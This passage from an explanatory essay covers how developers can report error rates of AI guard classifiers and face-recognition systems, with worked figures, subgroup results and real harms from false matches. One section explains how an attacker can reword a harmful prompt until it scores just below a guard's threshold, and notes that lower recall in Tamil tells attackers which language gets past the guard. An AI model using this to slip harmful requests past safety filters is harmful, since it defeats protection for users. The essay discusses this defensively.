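An operator can adapt the other figures to its own service. If half of its harmful prompts and half of its harmless prompts were in Tamil, it could expect a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of about 1.8%. The guard's drop in recall in Tamil is too large to be due to chance. Its false positive rate in Tamil is less certain, because three errors in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 8.5%. A Tamil-language service should therefore ask for a larger test before it lets the guard block anyone.

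Half a page is too short for a full account of the methods. A developer could put the scores and labels for all 1,000 prompts in an appendix, without the text of the prompts. Readers could then calculate the error rates at any threshold, and the developer could reuse the test because the prompts would be unpublished.

### Can buyers compare products without a single number?

It's fair to object that a company choosing among 20 guards can't study 20 curves, and that a sales brochure has room for only one figure. NIST partly accepts this objection. Its table of false matches by demographic group starts with a summary miss rate for each algorithm, so readers can look at the more accurate ones first. But NIST fixes the overall false match rate before comparing misses. Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) reports that NIST's Patrick Grother has long held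 that a single percentage can't express the accuracy of a face-recognition algorithm.

The equivalent for guard models would be recall at a false positive rate of 1%, measured on the same prompts for all products. Buyers could use this to rank the products, although the ranking could change at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

A buyer can also calculate a single number that reflects its priorities by deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. In the chatbot example, the guard misses 50 harmful requests and raises 9,990 false alarms at its normal threshold. At the lower threshold, it misses 10 and raises 49,950. The table counts each false alarm as one point and gives the total points for two buyers.

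| Cost of one miss | Threshold 2.33 | Threshold 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 14,990 | 50,950 |
| 2,000 false alarms | 109,990 | 69,950 |

The first buyer should choose the higher threshold and the second the lower one. The developer can't make this calculation for them because it doesn't know how serious a miss would be for each buyer, but it can publish the two error rates they need.

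### Do exact thresholds help people evade a filter?

Someone who knows both the threshold and the score of each prompt can reword a harmful request until it scores just below the threshold. The scores are more useful for this than the threshold, because they show an attacker whether each change of wording helps, even while the prompt stays blocked. An attacker who knows only that the threshold is 2.33 still has to work by trial and error, which anyone can do without knowing the threshold. Operators can make such attacks harder by hiding the scores and limiting repeated attempts. Secrecy achieves little for a classifier that anyone can download, since attackers can run it themselves and see every score.

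If an operator still wants to keep its threshold secret, it can publish both error rates at its "current setting" without revealing the threshold itself. For the police face search, the Home Office published the rate of correct identifications but not the false positive rate, even though the false positive rate would not have helped any suspect avoid being identified.

Publishing results by subgroup can be more dangerous than publishing thresholds. From the imaginary report, attackers could learn that they are about four times as likely to get a harmful prompt past the guard in Tamil as in English. If the weakness is severe and the harm serious, the developer may have good reason to withhold that line until it has fixed the problem. It could still give the figures to customers and outside testers in confidence. But Tamil-speaking users have an interest in knowing that the guard protects them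 less well, so the developer should set an end date for the delay.

### Do results by group require sensitive data?

To compare error rates by race or sex, testers need to record the race or sex of the people in the test, but the operator doesn't need to record it for all its customers. The National Physical Laboratory used 401 volunteers, and a guard's developer could ask the people who write its test prompts for this information. If testers include sex as a variable, ISO/IEC requires them to determine it by asking people or from their DNA. Many comparisons for text classifiers need no personal data, because the subgroups are languages, dialects, topics or categories of harm.

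People who volunteer for a test may write differently from other members of their group. And an operator that doesn't know which groups its users belong to will not notice if the classifier starts to fail one of those groups in real use. Some uncertainty will remain unless users are willing to share this information.

The choice of groups is also debatable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* points out that Black people in the United States may differ in appearance from people in East Africa, and that most studies use only a few broad categories. It is not known, for example, whether software performs differently for Vietnamese and Korean people. A report should therefore state how the tester defined each group, and readers should not assume a result for "Asian" faces applies to everyone the word could describe.

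### Equal error rates and harmful uses

A classifier can treat all groups equally in a test and still cause unequal harm. Suppose a chain of shops uses face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the software raises one false alert in every 10,000 visits, whatever the customer's race. The chain installs it in 60 shops in mainly Black neighborhoods and 20 in mainly white ones, each with 1,000 visits a day. The Black neighborhoods will have six false alerts a day and the white ones two. Making the software fairer wouldn't change this ratio, because it results from where the company installed the cameras.

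The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid had similar problems with face recognition, which it used disproportionately in non-white neighborhoods. The Federation of American Scientists describes how staff confronted customers because of false matches and, in one case, searched an 11-year-old girl. The software also had higher false positive rates in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Regulators banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

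People can also ignore evidence that the software is wrong. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match. She was eight months pregnant, and the surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not. A lower false positive rate would make such matches rarer, but the officers could have rejected this one from the footage.

For some uses, fewer errors would make things worse. A government that wanted to identify everyone at a peaceful protest would do more damage with accurate software than with inaccurate software. A developer who publishes low error rates therefore has not shown that a use is acceptable. The people deciding whether it is acceptable still need the error rates, because they can't weigh the harm of false alarms without knowing how many there will be and who will be affected.
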